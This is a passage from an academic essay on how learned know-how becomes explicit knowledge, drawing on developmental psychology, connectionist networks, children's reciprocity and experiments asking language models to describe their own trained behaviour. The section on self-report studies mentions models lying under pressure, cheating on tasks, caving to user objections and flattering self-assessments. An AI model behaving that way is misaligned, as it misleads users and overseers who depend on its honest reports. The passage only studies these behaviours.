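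An error can therefore be a sign of progress. A researcher who measured only accuracy would see the child get worse and then recover, and might conclude that the child had briefly forgotten something. One who tested the child only before and after the error would see no change.

The example also illustrates Karmiloff-Smith's claim that success drives redescription. The child's "un mouchoir" was already right, so she had no mistake to correct. On this theory, she can reflect on a procedure only once she has mastered it, and she does so to understand it better. Redescription happens separately for each skill rather than at a set age, and it occurs in adults as well as children.

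Karmiloff-Smith thinks that a child who gets everything right is ready for the next step, but standard training stops changing a network once it gets everything right. Suppose a network produces an output y where the correct answer is t, and training reduces the error ½(y − t)². The slope of this error with respect to any weight w is (y − t) multiplied by the slope of y with respect to w. When y equals t, the error's slope is zero, so training leaves the weight as it is.

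### Where a trained network stops

In 1987 the psychologist James McClelland gave a talk at Oxford about a small network that learned to judge which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children, the network at first considered only the weights and later took their distance from the centre into account. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had perhaps explained the implicit part of the problem but had missed the more important part, redescription.

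She and the philosopher Andy Clark developed this criticism in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). They agreed that networks are good models of the implicit level, but argued that networks stop there, whereas people go on to redescribe what they have learned. They described a network's knowledge as in the system but "not yet knowledge to the system".

The small network for win-stay, lose-shift shows what they meant. A researcher can also write its strategy as the list (1, 0, 0, 1), which gives the probability of cooperating after both players cooperated, after only the partner defected, after only the network defected, and after both defected. The list is knowledge to the researcher, who can subtract each number from 1 to get (0, 1, 1, 0), the strategy that always does the opposite. The network can run its strategy but cannot operate on it in this way, because it takes only the players' moves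 as input, never its own weights. To make the network play the opposite strategy, a researcher has to retrain it or edit its weights.

Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, compares such knowledge to the instinct of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding why this is useful, though a biologist can see why. Dennett also warns against exaggerating how closely a habit is tied to the task in which it was learned. A trained pianist will probably learn to play organ pedals faster than a beginner would, even though she practised only with her hands. Knowledge can therefore transfer to a new task to some extent without having been redescribed.

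Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a network might go further by copying itself and then removing the least relevant units from the copy. The pruned copy would be simpler and easier to manipulate, while the original kept doing the task. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, considered this the most original idea in their paper. But she had tried to work out a similar scheme without pruning, and could not think of two tasks for which copying a whole network would clearly help.

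Abrahamsen also doubts that children need new representations. When researchers ask a child to draw a man who does not exist, a child who has begun to gain access to her drawing routine may leave out a leg, and a more advanced child may swap an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith would say that the child has rewritten her routine for drawing people so that its parts are available separately. Abrahamsen points out that the child already had a concept of a leg and may simply have learned to use it to find the matching part of the routine. That would require a new mental process but no new representation of the skill.

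Abrahamsen acknowledges a difficulty with this alternative. A general process ought to improve many skills at about the same time, but Karmiloff-Smith says that each skill develops on its own schedule. However, Abrahamsen notes that in several areas children reach the three levels at similar ages (three to four, five, and six to seven), which may mean the schedules are less separate than Karmiloff-Smith says.

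The disagreement matters for norms because a person would describe her habit in the same words whichever account is right. Suppose a woman who has always returned favours says for the first time, "I return favours". On Karmiloff-Smith's account, she has re-coded the habit itself. If Abrahamsen is right, she may only have noticed the habit and applied a concept she already had.

### Whether language comes first

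Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that people can use language because they can redescribe what they know. Dennett argued that redescription depends, at least partly, on learning a language. He imagines a mother who says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" to a child too young to understand the words. The child starts saying them near the stove, and sometimes elsewhere, as a half-understood commentary on what she is doing. The sounds become familiar objects in her memory, and she can recall them, compare them and work out what they have in common. Eventually she can silently give her activities labels of her own.

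A label helps because it replaces a difficult task with an easy one. If you are searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key, Dennett says, you can tick each box you open, and then look for ticks instead of remembering which boxes you have tried. He thinks concepts are internal labels of this kind. A polar bear knows how to deal with snow expertly, but without a label it cannot think about snow in general.

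Dennett presents this story as speculation. It does fit the familiar fact that adults say "share" and "that's not fair" to children long before the children can explain either phrase. A child might use "not fair" for any disappointment at first and only gradually connect it with unequal treatment. But the story does not explain how children learn norms that adults never mention, such as how close to stand to a stranger.

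### Two attempts to build redescription

Brook tested whether an existing type of network could redescribe its knowledge. A cascade-correlation network starts with no hidden units. When training stops reducing its errors, the algorithm adds a hidden unit, fixes that unit's incoming weights and continues training. Each new unit receives the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier units, so later features build on earlier ones without overwriting them. This layering resembles the levels in Karmiloff-Smith's theory.

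The results were mixed. Brook trained one network on a version of the French article task and found errors like those Karmiloff-Smith reported, along with changes in how the network represented the articles. Another network learned to count short series and compare their sizes, and some of what it learned carried over from one task to another. But a study of networks learning artificial grammars suggested that earlier learning helped only when the new task looked similar to the old one, whereas redescribed knowledge should also help with a task that looks different but has the same structure. The algorithm also conflicts with Karmiloff-Smith's account because it adds a unit when the errors are still too large, and she says that redescription follows success.

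Andrew Lampinen and McClelland came closer in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* (2020). We can write a network with weights W as y = f(x; W), where x is its input and y its output. In their design, a second network H produces W from a pattern of activity z, so W = H(z). z represents a task, such as winning a particular game. Because z is activity rather than a set of weights, another network can take it as input and change it.

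Lampinen and colleagues trained a network, T, to turn the pattern z for winning a game into a close approximation of the pattern for losing it. After learning from some games, T could do the same for others. The win-stay, lose-shift network cannot perform this kind of operation on itself. Lampinen also explored using language to specify z directly, which could eventually let someone describe a task in words and get a network that performs it.

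McClelland concludes that something is still missing. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, the learner starts the process herself and constructs the new description, but in this work Lampinen decided what to transform and trained the network to do it. The order also differs, because the pattern z exists before the weights it produces, whereas a child starts with a working skill and describes it afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that networks can operate on descriptions of know-how, but not that they will produce such descriptions from know-how they already have.

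### Words as a public re-coding

Clark gave language a much larger role in *Word and Action* (2000), seven years after *The Cognizer's Innards*. He argues that moral understanding depends on two resources working together: the kind of practised skill that networks and animals have, and the words and rules of a public language. Words are re-codings that earlier generations worked out and each child inherits. A beginner at poker might see little in common between 9, 10, jack, queen, king and 10, jack, queen, king, ace. Once she has learned to call both hands a "straight", the similarity is obvious because they have the same label.

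Clark's main evidence is an experiment with chimpanzees. The animals first learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and a different token with pairs of unlike objects, such as a cup and a shoe. They could then learn to judge whether two pairs showed the same relation. Two cups and two shoes do, as do a cup with a shoe and a ball with a banana, but two cups and a cup with a shoe do not. Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn this. Clark argues that each pair reminded the trained animals of a token, so they only had to judge whether two tokens matched, which is easier than comparing relations.

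Clark thinks words such as "promise", "greedy" and "right" do the same for people. The word "promise" lets a child treat an unpaid loan and a betrayed secret alike, and then learn what follows from breaking any promise. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus regarded maxims like "don't tell lies" as aids that experts outgrow, and Churchland called stated rules a "pale and partial reflection" of moral knowledge. Clark replies that this is like calling a plough a pale reflection of a farmer's ability to farm, when the plough lets her work land she otherwise couldn't.

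Words also allow people to correct a norm together. Two flatmates may each believe in doing their share, but if one counts cooking and the other counts cleaning, each thinks the other is taking advantage and starts to do less. If they were playing tit-for-tat, they could retaliate indefinitely. Once one of them says what she has been counting, they can agree on a list that includes both. Clark argues that much moral reasoning works this way. People summarise their needs, exchange proposals and look for a course of action that everyone can accept.

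Clark argues that moral rules can guide people's own conduct, and not just their judgements of others, because people also judge themselves. Before acting, someone may ask how she would feel if another person did the same thing, or whether her plan is greedy. She learned to ask these questions from public discussions of other people's behaviour, and they can now change what she does.

Labels can restrict thought as well as extend it, because a vocabulary that makes some patterns obvious makes others harder to notice. A new label can also change the norm it describes. In Clark's example, calling patients' right to refuse life-prolonging treatment the "right to die" makes it easier to argue that doctors may help patients to die.

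In his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), Churchland agrees that language extends the reach of moral thought. He says that most moral progress has been in laws and institutions, with comparatively little in individual character, and thinks the average modern North American is probably little better morally than someone who lived in the ancient Levant. But he denies that language created moral thinking, since baboons and wolves share, form alliances, betray one another and expel members of the group without words. He adds that a rule is useless to anyone who lacks the skill to recognise the cases it covers.

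In *Making Moral Space*, his answer to Churchland, Clark accepts that rules depend on this skill. He still objects that getting on well in a group is not yet morality. He argues that people who act morally must be able to give reasons, consider other points of view and ask whether their own desires are acceptable, and that they need language to do so. Clark admits that the experiment with chimpanzees gives this claim only weak support.

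This part of the dispute is largely about what to call "moral". A group can maintain a social norm without anyone giving reasons for it. Whether words help someone learn a norm is a more factual question. The experiment is good evidence that labels can make relations easier to learn, but it does not show that a learner needs labels for norms. Stern judging, for example, depends on a relation between two facts, yet two hidden units can compute it without any words. Clark's case is stronger for revising norms than for learning them. The flatmates could each have kept adjusting their habits for years without finding out that they were counting different things.

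### Asking language models what they have learned

Language models allow a direct test of the 1993 thesis. A researcher can train a model to behave in a new way without describing the behaviour to it, and then ask the model what it does. If training leaves knowledge in the system but not available to it, the model should be unable to describe the behaviour. Unlike the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith discussed, language models already have a large vocabulary for describing behaviour, including their own, before this training begins.

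Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models can describe a policy they learned only from examples of choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. Each example was a question with two options, such as a guaranteed sum of money or a gamble, and none used words such as "risk". In one version, the model learned to always choose the riskier option. When asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself in terms such as "bold". A model trained to make the safer choices described itself as cautious.

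Both models started with the same general knowledge, so guessing from how AI models usually behave would have led them to the same answer. The difference in their answers must have come from the choices that each was trained to make. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the 1993 thesis, which holds that, without further redescription, a network cannot report anything it has learned.

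A more recent experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to stop using garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned by imitating recipes in which a program had replaced each banned ingredient, for example butter with olive oil. A second version wrote its own recipes and received a higher reward the more of the five ingredients it left out. Agarwal expected the second version to be better at reporting the ban, because it had to infer from the reward which ingredients to leave out.

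A third version was rewarded for avoiding the five ingredients when asked to describe its own cooking and for including them when asked to describe a chef's. Agarwal then asked all the versions four kinds of question on 100 dishes that they had not seen in training.

| Result | Untrained | Imitation | Reward for avoiding | Reward depending on the cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five when choosing ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
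| Mentioned at least one when describing a chef's version | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Average number named as ones it would avoid, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Named at least one when told that it had been trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

Imitation and the simple reward both produced a reliable habit, but the models became worse at naming what they avoided. They also largely stopped mentioning the ingredients in descriptions of other people's cooking. Agarwal concludes that these models had learned something closer to "don't write garlic" than to "I avoid garlic". The simple reward had the stronger effect, probably because it depended only on whether the five words appeared, while imitating recipes kept the models using much of their ordinary cooking knowledge.

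Showing the model what to say did not solve the problem either. Agarwal added 20 examples, about 2% of the imitation data, in which the model answered questions about itself by listing all five banned ingredients. It still named only 0.16 of the five on average. When told about its training, it named at least one ingredient 43% of the time, up from 19%. But it also complied less often, in 78% of cases instead of 90%. This was a single training run, so the exact figures may not hold up.

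The naming scores need careful interpretation. The untrained model had learned no ban, but when Agarwal told it that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, it named at least one of the five 65% of the time. These are common ingredients that some people avoid for their health, so a guess will often include one. The highest average score, 0.76, came from the version that almost never followed the ban. Five is also not a realistic maximum, because few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients.

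To say that they avoid garlic, the models that followed the ban had to write "garlic", which their training discouraged. They might have had some record of the ban but been unable to express it. Agarwal could test this by listing ingredients in the question and asking the model to answer with a letter. If a model could pick out the banned ingredients, its failure to name them would show only that it avoided writing certain words.

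Agarwal gives a different reason to think the information was available. When a model was asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers correctly predicted whether its recipe would leave out each of the five ingredients 87.8% of the time. The best probe of the model's hidden activity, recorded before it began to write, was correct 83.8% of the time. Guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been correct 77.4% of the time. Agarwal infers that the models could use the information about the ban and say what they would cook with, but could not list their constraints on request.

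These accurate predictions cannot show that a model which follows the ban can report it, because they came from a model that was not following it. Agarwal does not say which model the figures describe, but its recipes left out garlic only 19% of the time, while both models that had learned the ban left out all five ingredients in more than nine recipes out of ten. A model could use its knowledge of how people usually cook a dish both to answer the question and to write the recipe. Agarwal makes a similar point about the probe, which might have detected the type of cuisine instead of the ban, since a Scandinavian salmon dish would contain no soy sauce anyway.

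### Whether a model is describing itself

Agarwal's untrained model shows that an answer can sound like self-knowledge without being about the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied this problem on a much larger scale. They measured how twelve models or model versions behaved in nine sets of tests, covering behaviors such as lying under pressure, bias and cheating on tasks. They then asked each model to predict how often it would show a given behavior in each situation.

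One set of tests, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The situations were subjects such as law or biology, and the model had to predict its rate for each. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A score of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that the predictions did not indicate where the behaviour was more common. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour.

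| What the models saw | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which scored 0.53. Three much larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

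In one set of tests, the models may have failed because they behaved so much alike that there was little about any one of them to know. They mostly found the same subjects difficult. But in tests where they acted as customer-service agents, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for what the models had in common, a model's answers about the exact questions still improved the prediction slightly. This is a faint sign of self-knowledge, but they caution that the model might just have read the questions differently from the other models.

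Asking about "you" clearly made the answers more flattering. When models had only a description of the situation, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

Seeing a record of its past behaviour helped a model somewhat, with a score of 0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 with the same record, which suggests that any competent reader could use it. This is closer to Abrahamsen's account than to Karmiloff-Smith's, because a model that reads its own record is applying concepts it already has to behaviour it can observe, as an outsider would.

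Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make some accurate predictions about themselves, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Agarwal's extra examples also changed the model's behaviour, making it less compliant. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, however, the original skill remains in place when a new description appears. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed redescribing a copy of the network, which would leave the original unchanged.

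### How the results could all be true

The three experiments tested different kinds of knowledge. Betley and colleagues asked about a model's overall tendency, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how a tendency varied from one situation to another. A model could report its overall tendency accurately without being able to predict this variation. Suppose a model gives in to objections 60% of the time in law, 70% in biology and 80% in history. If it predicts 70% for each, it gets its average exactly right, but it would score zero in Blandfort and Pawar's study because its predictions do not vary.

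The habits differed too. A model trained to take risks can call itself bold without doing anything its training discouraged, whereas Agarwal's models had to write forbidden words. Betley and colleagues also taught a single, consistent policy with a familiar name. Most of the tendencies in Blandfort and Pawar's study were by-products of training on many other things, and a tendency such as giving in more often about history than about law has no familiar name. GPT-4o is also much larger than the model Agarwal used, which might explain some of the difference.

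A possible common explanation is that language models use some of the same internal features to act and to talk about action. Training a model to choose gambles may strengthen a general feature for boldness, which then also affects the words the model uses to describe itself. On this view, the training changed the habit and the description together, and the model did not arrive at the description by examining its habit. This would explain why a model can report a broad trait but not exactly when it shows it, and why suppressing a word affects both cooking and talk about cooking.

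Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for the limit. A model's answer to one question depends on its activity while it processes that question, so training could connect a report to that activity. But how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations is a fact about its weights that no single piece of processing contains. This is a more specific version of the claim that the knowledge is in the system but not available to it. The suggestion is untested. If it is correct, the 1993 thesis could still be right about rates and patterns across many situations, even though Betley and colleagues' results count against it for broad traits.

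A correct report is therefore weak evidence of redescription. Suppose two language models learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and one reports, "I return cooperation and punish defection." It could have given the same report before training, because people have written a lot about tit-for-tat and a model can guess that the strategy is likely. If the moves are still in its context, it could also read them and describe the pattern as any observer would. Even if the report changes with training, a shared feature could be responsible for the change.

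Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by training one copy of a model to play tit-for-tat and another to play win-stay, lose-shift, then questioning both in a new conversation that contains no record of the games. Both copies cooperate with a cooperative partner, so a general remark about being cooperative would not distinguish them. Researchers can instead ask what each copy would do after it had defected and its partner had cooperated, because only the tit-for-tat player should then cooperate. If each copy describes its own rule correctly, and the untrained model does not favour either rule, guessing is no longer a good explanation.

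In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, an agent can take redescribed knowledge apart and use it, so a correct description is not enough. To test for this, the researchers could ask each copy to keep its strategy but reverse its response to one of the four outcomes, without telling it what the strategy is. A model that had only acquired a habit and a matching way of talking might describe its rule correctly but be unable to change one part of it. A model that succeeded might have worked out its rule by imagining a few rounds and noticing what it would do, which is closer to Abrahamsen's account. But it would still be able to use its know-how as information, which the networks of 1993 could not do.

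## Behaviour that would tell the accounts apart, and what people show

Most of the behaviour described so far fits more than one account. When a child shares with a generous partner, the partner's generosity may have shifted her internal state, she may feel that keeping everything would be wrong, or she may have learned to recognise a favour. Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, argues that researchers need contrastive tests, in which one theory predicts a behaviour in one condition and a named rival predicts it in another. A researcher who checks only a favourite theory's predictions may collect data that fit the rival just as well.

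### Seven tests

A pause in play between two partners could distinguish the accounts. The one-number agent with a feedback weight of 2 forgives at once if its partner cooperates straight after a third defection. If a long break comes first, h settles at −0.957, and the partner then has to cooperate three times before the agent forgives, as h rises to −0.72, then −0.42, then 0.16. An agent that consults a permanent record of moves should behave the same with or without the pause. If the record fades, the pause should make the agent more forgiving.

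The order of a partner's moves is less useful for distinguishing the accounts. If the partner cooperates once and defects three times in four rounds, the one-number agent retaliates only when the cooperative move came first, but so would an agent with the rule "defect after three defections in a row".

Even the prediction about pauses is specific to one agent. If its feedback weight were below 1, h would drift towards 0 during the break and the grudge would fade. Every account leaves some details like this open, so the table gives the most natural prediction of each. The embodied predictions assume that a skill depends on a body, a setting and a partner who responds. The re-coding predictions assume that behaviour follows a learned feature wherever that feature occurs, and that people describe a skill only after mastering it.

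| Test | Dynamical | Embodied | Re-coding | Does it separate the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and timing of past moves | Both matter, and a pause can change the next move | The timing of live responses matters most | Only recorded moves matter, unless timing is itself a learned feature | Pauses can; order cannot, because a rule can mention order |
| Recovery after a disturbance | Full after a small one, perhaps not after a large one | Depends on a partner who responds | Follows once the agent re-classifies the event, for example as an accident | Only if an explanation alone restores cooperation; all predict some recovery |
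| Transfer to new partners, roles and surroundings | Good where the exchange works in the same way | Good where the setting and the skill are similar | Good wherever the feature applies, however different the case looks | Yes, if the new case shares the relation and little else |
| Rewording of the same situation | No change if the moves are the same | Little change in a live exchange | Change only if the wording suggests a different category | Weakly; all can absorb either result |
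| Distraction | Little effect | Little effect on experts, more on beginners | Harms use of a stated rule, but not of a learned feature | Separates stated rules from everything else |
| Order of development | Sudden shifts as reactions strengthen | Live exchanges before games with fixed rules | Simple clues before relations, and doing before saying | Partly |
| Ability to state the norm | No prediction | Unnecessary for skill | Comes after mastery | No; all can absorb silence, and an observer could give the same report |

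Transfer may be the most revealing test. If a child who has learned to repay toys with toys also repays someone for keeping her secret, without further practice, she has probably learned a feature that covers both favours, since they look nothing alike. Few experiments on people compare the accounts this directly, but several are relevant to one or more of the tests.

### When children begin to repay

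In *The emergence of contingent reciprocity in young children*, Warneken and Tomasello (2013) gave 2- and 3-year-olds the chance to help or share with a partner who had or had not done the same for them. In the sharing test, the child ran out of items she needed for a game, and her partner, a puppet, either gave her some of its own or kept them. The 3-year-olds later shared more if their partner had shared with them, but the 2-year-olds did not. Earlier help from the partner did not affect how much children helped at either age. However, the children helped almost every time and gave up nothing by doing so, so there was little room for an effect.

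Older children do not always repay the person who was kind to them. *Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us* (Chernyak, Leimgruber and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which 330 children aged 4 to 8 played a computer game with four animal characters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, a character could give the child a virtual sticker at a loss to itself, or take stickers away. Children paid back the particular characters that had harmed them. When a character had been kind, they were generous in general but did not favour that character, although they remembered which one it was.

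These results seem to conflict, since Warneken and Tomasello found that even 3-year-olds' sharing depended on what their partner had done. The number of partners could explain the difference. A child who deals with one partner at a time will seem to be repaying a favour even if good treatment makes her generous to whoever comes next. Having her choose among four characters can show whether she favours the one who treated her well.

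An agent with a single internal state would show generalised kindness, but a single state cannot explain why the same children retaliated against the individuals who had harmed them. The children could tell the characters apart and remembered who had helped, yet they did not use this information to return help. So they had the features that direct reciprocity requires but had not connected them to the right action, a gap that re-coding of inputs does not explain.

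Learning a norm seems to help close that gap. The children in Chernyak and colleagues' experiments did not agree that they themselves should repay helpers until they were about 7, but a short training in the norm made younger children repay their helpers more. In *Grudges come naturally to kids* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2019), an article for a general audience, the researchers call this kind of reciprocity "neither natural nor intuitive". That may be too strong, because Kettler and colleagues' rats favoured former helpers although nobody had taught them a norm in words. But the rats had practised exchanging food, so both results are consistent with direct reciprocity needing some kind of experience.

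Children also respond to more than the amount they receive. In Vogelsang and Tomasello's *Giving Is Nicer than Taking* (2016), a puppet divided resources between itself and a child, either by giving from its own pile or by taking from the child's. The child ended up with the same amount either way, yet 3- and 5-year-olds gave less back to a puppet that had taken. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2018) found that children reciprocate more when a benefactor meant to benefit them. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* (2026) extends the effect to motives that children learn about only after the act.

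An agent whose only input is the number of stickers it receives could not behave like this. A dynamical agent could, but only if its input already distinguished giving from taking. The evidence therefore supports re-coding as an explanation of what children respond to, but it does not establish how one exchange affects the next.

There is less evidence about recovery. Messer, Burgess and colleagues (2017), in *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating*, paired children with an average age of about six. Each child could choose a larger or smaller reward for the partner without reducing their own. When a selfish partner became generous, the children became more generous too. All the accounts predict this, so a more useful experiment would vary how long the partner had been selfish. The one-number agent resumes cooperating sooner after a short run of defections than after a long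 one.

### Protests at somebody else's mistake

In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues tested whether young children would enforce the rules of a game they had only just learned. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* (Brinck, 2014) describes how an adult showed 2- and 3-year-olds two actions, calling one "daxing" and treating the other as an accident. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet said it was going to dax and then did the wrong action. The 3-year-olds protested and told the puppet what to do, but the 2-year-olds did not. The mistake did not harm the children, so their protests are better evidence of rule-following than retaliation against a partner would be.

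Brinck objects that the experiment is about a constitutive rule, which defines what counts as daxing, as the rules of chess define checkmate. A puppet that makes the wrong move has failed to dax, rather than daxed badly. Similarly, she argues, someone with a forged diploma is not a teacher, whereas a qualified teacher who keeps arriving late is still a teacher but has broken a norm. The children said things like "I'll show you, this is how you dax!", which sounds more like explaining a word than condemning an offence. A better test would have the puppet dax correctly but in a way that frightened the other players.

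Brinck believes that social norms start as a practical skill in the first year of life, when infants engage emotionally with other people. This matches the embodied account's prediction that norms appear in live exchanges before children understand games with fixed rules. The daxing experiment cannot test that prediction, because it includes only the game.

Her objection is fair but does not apply to all the evidence. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) cite experiments in which the protests of 2- and 3-year-olds depended on who owned an object, whether someone had come to harm, and whether the offender belonged to the child's group. A child who objects when someone takes another person's property is not correcting a mistake about the meaning of a word.

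### An innate system for rules, or a learned one

Children's early protests might suggest that they are born ready to look for rules. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people in all societies have the same two innate mechanisms for norms, although the rules themselves differ. One mechanism detects that the local community has a norm and works out its content. The other stores the resulting rule and motivates the person to keep it and to punish people who break it. They argued that norms exist in every society, affect survival and reproduction, appear early without teaching, and motivate people even when they expect no reward.

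In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) replies that none of these facts requires innate machinery for norms. Societies with similar problems may find similar solutions. Reading is important too, but it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early appearance would be good evidence only if children had too little information to learn from, but adults reveal a lot about norms without meaning to, through emotional reactions and casual remarks. Even intrinsic motivation can be learned. If adults keep smiling at a child for standing up when they enter a room, she may come to enjoy standing up for its own sake.

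Heyes proposes two kinds of process instead. Implicit processes are fast, automatic forms of learning, attention and motivation that people inherit and share with many other animals. They are not specific to norms. A child learns that giving a toy leads to a hug in the same way she learns that reaching leads to a toy. Explicit processes are slower and conscious, and use rules about what people may or must do. Children learn these rules, and how to reason with them, from other people. Explicit processes become more influential in middle childhood.

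Heyes's account explains why people often confuse what is common with what is right. In one study she cites, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, saying things such as "that's not allowed". A mechanism dedicated to prescriptions should not make this mistake so readily. A defender of innate mechanisms could say that what is common is usually a good clue to what people require. Heyes answers that the defender would then need to specify when relying on this clue was useful, and show that people make the mistake under those conditions.

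Differences between societies and individuals suggest that culture shapes the explicit processes. Heyes reports that from age 3 Chinese children favour people who have helped others, and that German children do so from age 5. Among people aged 5 to 86, those with more formal education also score higher on tests of moral reasoning. These comparisons count against an innate system that matures on a fixed schedule, but they do not rule out one whose development depends on experience.

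The daxing protests could provide a more direct test. On Heyes's account, the puppet's move is unpleasant because the child has just seen a different one, and she has learned that words like "stop" change what others do. If so, the child should protest less when the wrong move is equally familiar. If a researcher has rewarded her for doing the opposite of what an adult does, she should protest when the puppet copies the adult correctly. If she is instead applying a rule, neither change should matter much.

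Schmidt and colleagues say that many studies have already controlled for familiarity and still found that children protest selectively. They prefer a middle position, that children have no innate system for norms but can share goals and intentions with others from their second year, and so come to understand how "we" do things. Heyes replies that these studies have rarely tested competing predictions from two theories. She is right about the design, but the existing results still count against the simplest version of her explanation, because children do not protest against unfamiliar actions in every context. Children might have learned more complex associations with context, but Heyes would need to specify them before the experiment.

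On Heyes's distinction, explicit processes tend to interfere with one another, while implicit ones do not. A distraction such as counting backwards should therefore disrupt someone who is working out whether she owes a favour more than someone who repays it from habit. But Heyes allows that an explicit rule can become automatic with enough practice, as driving does, so a norm that survives distraction may still have been learned as an explicit rule.

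### Several processes behind one norm

Heyes wants psychologists to study normative behaviour without assuming that people have rules in their heads. She divides the behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary (statements about what people ought to do). The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews (2023) agree with much of this, but doubt that she has removed rules from the subject. They point out that compliance must be compliance with something, and that the obvious candidate is a rule.

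Heyes answers that compliance is just the part of a person's behaviour that other group members maintain by their reactions. An observer can therefore find norms by measuring whether reactions make a behaviour more common. As Brandom's point about punishment implies, these measurements do not determine which rule the group is enforcing.

Westra and Andrews define a normative regularity as a pattern of conformity within a community that its members maintain by encouraging it or discouraging departures from it. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, they argue that many different processes produce such patterns. Someone might learn to walk on an escalator because standing still gets her jostled. Skiers mostly stay on the marked runs because those lead to the lift and the car park, although the ski patrol also scolds people who leave them. A skier who stays on the runs may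 not know about the rule that the patrol enforces.

The definition has odd consequences, which Westra and Andrews accept. Mormon crickets march in swarms because each chases the cricket in front and flees the one behind, which would eat it. Under the definition, this is a normative regularity. Westra and Andrews suggest that researchers with narrower interests could study only patterns that continue after the sanctions stop.

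A greater weakness is that this pluralism makes few general predictions, as Westra and Andrews acknowledge. If any process can support a norm, almost any result is compatible with the theory. The theory is more useful as a reason to ask which processes support a particular norm, and whether they are the same for everyone who follows it.

Experiments with adults support the idea that several processes work at once. Heyes describes economic games in which people with experience of institutions that punish stinginess gave more to others, but did not punish stingy players more. They had probably acquired a habit of giving rather than a belief that giving is right, because the belief should also have made them punish more. Verbal information can also override this kind of learning, since telling players about a partner's reputation makes them learn less from the partner's actual moves. Fear of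 retaliation is not the only motive for generosity. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, report that people give away about 28% of their money on average when the recipient cannot reject the offer.

Live interaction can sometimes take the place of a norm. *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, by Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, describes a game in which two players repeatedly moved towards one of two rewards, and neither got a bonus if both went to the same one. Some players could watch each other and change direction, while others had to commit at the start. When the rewards were 1 and 2 cents, players who could watch each other mostly adjusted as they went along. When the larger reward was 4 cents, they formed more stable norms, such as taking turns, than players who had to commit at the start.

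This is good evidence that the coupling between people matters, as the dynamical account holds, but coupling alone does not determine whether a norm will form, because the stakes mattered too. Hawkins and colleagues add that simulated agents with very simple habits can converge on shared conventions, so we may not be able to tell from a group's behaviour how sophisticated its members are.

People often follow a norm before they can state it. By the age of 3, children share according to how a partner has treated them, about four years before they agree that they should repay helpers. Adults, too, often act first and find a reason afterwards. But the order can also be reversed. Chernyak and colleagues describe young children as knowing the norm of reciprocity before they repay particular helpers, and teaching them the norm changed what they did. That case does not fit well with Karmiloff-Smith's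 levels, which put mastery before description.

### Networks that have already read about reciprocity

Experimenters can accidentally teach people the norm they are testing. *Five-Year-Old Preschoolers' Sharing is Influenced by Anticipated Reciprocation* criticises an earlier study in which 4-year-olds chose between two partners, both of whom had promised to share with anyone who shared with them. Hearing this may have encouraged the children to share. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with language models, because their training text probably includes proverbs about returning favours, analyses of tit-for-tat, and papers about daxing.

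The order of development is hard to interpret in a language model. A child may share for years before she can explain why, but a language model learns from descriptions of reciprocity before it plays any games. If copies saved later in training both described and practised reciprocity better than earlier ones, this might only mean that they had read more, or learned more from what they read. Heyes argues from how much information is available to children, but the same argument would not work here, because the training text contains so much about reciprocity that a model's success reveals little about which kind of learning produced it.

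Pauses and distractions also work differently as tests of a language model. Nothing happens inside a standard model between one prompt and the next, so a researcher who wants a week to pass has to write "a week later", which tests how the model responds to a description of a pause. A distracting second task adds text to the prompt, and that text could change the model's answer even if the task used up none of its capacity. The researcher would need to compare the task's effect with that of irrelevant text of the same length.

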